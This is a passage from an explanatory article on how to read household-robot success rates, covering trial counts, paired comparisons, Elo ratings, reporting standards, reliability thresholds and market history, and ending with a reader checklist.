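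The average success rate for the three chores also depends on how often each is done. Figure ran each chore equally often, which gives 56%. If a family wanted its beds made every day and its toys tidied once a week, the robot would succeed about 64% of the time across those two chores.

Sunday's 99.1% success rate covers even fewer tasks. The company says its base model is also learning to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but that it hasn't yet tested these skills to the same standard as folding. Readers can't infer their success rates from the folding rate, even though all the skills share a base model.

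### Better ways to test

The simplest improvement is to run more trials under matched conditions. In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones to compare a pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, with policies trained for a single task. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task policies on nearly all the tasks.

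If half the real trials went to each kind of policy, a difference of about 5 percentage points in their overall success rates would stand out from chance. In simulation, 1 point would be enough. Differences on individual tasks would be harder to detect, because each task gets only a fraction of the trials. The study is strong evidence that pretraining helps, but it was designed to compare training methods, so a buyer can't use it to predict how often a robot will succeed in an unfamiliar home.

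Testing two policies in the same scene can also save trials. Suppose policies A and B each attempt the same 100 scenes, with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 50 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 30 |

Policies A and B attempted the same 100 scenes, and A succeeded in 65 while B succeeded in 55. If they had attempted unrelated scenes, this difference could easily be chance. But because the scenes were the same, the results can be compared scene by scene. In 80 scenes, both policies succeeded or both failed, so those scenes don't help show which policy is better. In the other 20, only one policy succeeded, and in 15 of those it was A. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

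RoboArena's comparisons on real robots also pair policies, and because they are blind, volunteers can't favour their own. In the standard formula for Elo ratings, policy A should beat policy B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Since every policy gets a rating on the same scale, testers don't have to try every possible pair. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this suits robotics because each trial is so expensive, and that tasks supplied by many people make it harder to tune a policy to the test.

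The method relies on volunteers reporting all their results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams often left some of their assigned evaluations unfinished, and discusses this as a form of benchmark hacking. Missing results can bias the comparison unless they are random. Suppose two equal policies each win 50 of 100 comparisons, and a team fails to report ten that its own policy lost. Its policy would then appear to win 56% of the time and gain a lead of about 39 points.

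The Solve, a standard proposed by Sunday, is for reporting single results rather than comparisons. It would require developers to report performance, scope and the amount of adaptation needed together, which would prevent much of the confusion over the term "zero-shot". Figure's test also fits this format, with 56% success on three chores with new objects in 30 homes and no extra data from any of those homes. Readers still couldn't compare Figure's and Sunday's results directly, but they could see why.

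Sunday has an interest in the standard because it wrote the definition and then announced that its own robot was the first to meet it. The definition requires "reliable performance" but sets no minimum success rate. Developers also choose their own scope, so they could get a better result by leaving out difficult objects. Sunday declared its scope before testing, so it couldn't drop garments after seeing the failures, but it could still have chosen easier ones at the start. The standard would be stronger if it also required results for each home and a count of interventions.

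### How reliable does a home robot need to be?

The answer depends on how much a success helps and how much a failure costs. Let b be the time a success saves and c the time a failure wastes. If the robot succeeds with probability p, it saves time on average only if

p > c / (b + c).

Suppose folding a shirt by hand takes 30 seconds, and picking up a shirt the robot has dropped wastes another 30. The robot saves time if it succeeds on more than half of its attempts. Having the robot put away a wine glass might save only 10 seconds, while cleaning up a broken one takes 10 minutes. For that job the robot needs a success rate above 98.4%, even before counting the price of the glass. If someone has to check every item, the required rate is higher, and for quick jobs the robot may never be worth using.

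This is one reason so many companies start with laundry. It also helps settle a disagreement between Rivière and Denain, who argue that a household robot's range of skills matters more than its reliability at each one, and Sunday, which argues that a robot with 60% reliability at everything may be less useful than one that does a few valuable jobs well. Range matters most for chores in which failure does little harm. A robot that puts away 60% of the toys has still saved someone some work, but few people would let it handle wine glasses.

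A robot's overall success rate doesn't measure how often it breaks something or hurts someone, which a household needs to know. These accidents may be only a tiny share of its failures. A company would need about 300,000 tasks without an injury to show that its robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 tasks. At 20 tasks a day, reaching that number would take 41 years in one home but 15 days across a thousand homes. Companies will therefore learn most about rare accidents after they have sold many robots, which is a good reason to limit a robot's speed and strength from the beginning.

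Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at around $20,000. Whether Sunday's robot has reached that level for laundry depends on whether success is counted per garment or per load. It succeeded with 99.1% of garments, but it would need 99.3% to finish 90% of 15-garment loads. The 95% interval for its success rate on whole loads runs from about 76% to 94%, so the true rate could be above or below 90%.

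Earlier laundry machines show that customers won't accept just any combination of price and performance. Laundroid, a Japanese folding machine, cost $16,000, and its maker filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Another machine, FoldiMate, appeared repeatedly at the CES trade show but never reached customers. 凤凰网科技 cites high costs and poor reliability as important reasons for these failures. Weave Robotics now sells its Isaac robot for about $8,000, or $449 a month, which is still expensive for a household that only wants its clothes folded.

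Speed matters less at home than in a factory. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot could be five times slower than a person without losing its value, as long as it works while the user is out. But a slow robot needs to be reliable without supervision. If it jams on the second of 15 shirts in the morning, the last 13 will still be in the basket when the user comes home.

Who fixes a failure also matters, because a household has to rely on remote staff or do the work itself. If a robot folds 99.1% of garments successfully, a family that washes 45 garments a week would have a folding failure about once every two and a half weeks, which most people could probably tolerate. A robot that tried to make one bed a day and succeeded 67% of the time would leave two or three unmade every week.

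### Checklist for reading a success rate

1. How many trials were there, and what is the 95% interval?
2. How many homes did the robot work in, and how many trials took place in each?
3. What was one trial: a single object, a full load or a whole chore?
4. Did success mean finishing the job, and how good did the result have to be?
5. How long could the robot take, and how many times could it retry?
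6. How often did people help, and did those trials count as failures?
7. Which of the place, the objects and the task were new to the robot?
8. Who chose the tasks and the policy version, and did they choose before seeing the results?
9. What happened in the failed trials, and who had to put things right?
10. Has anyone without a financial interest checked the scores?
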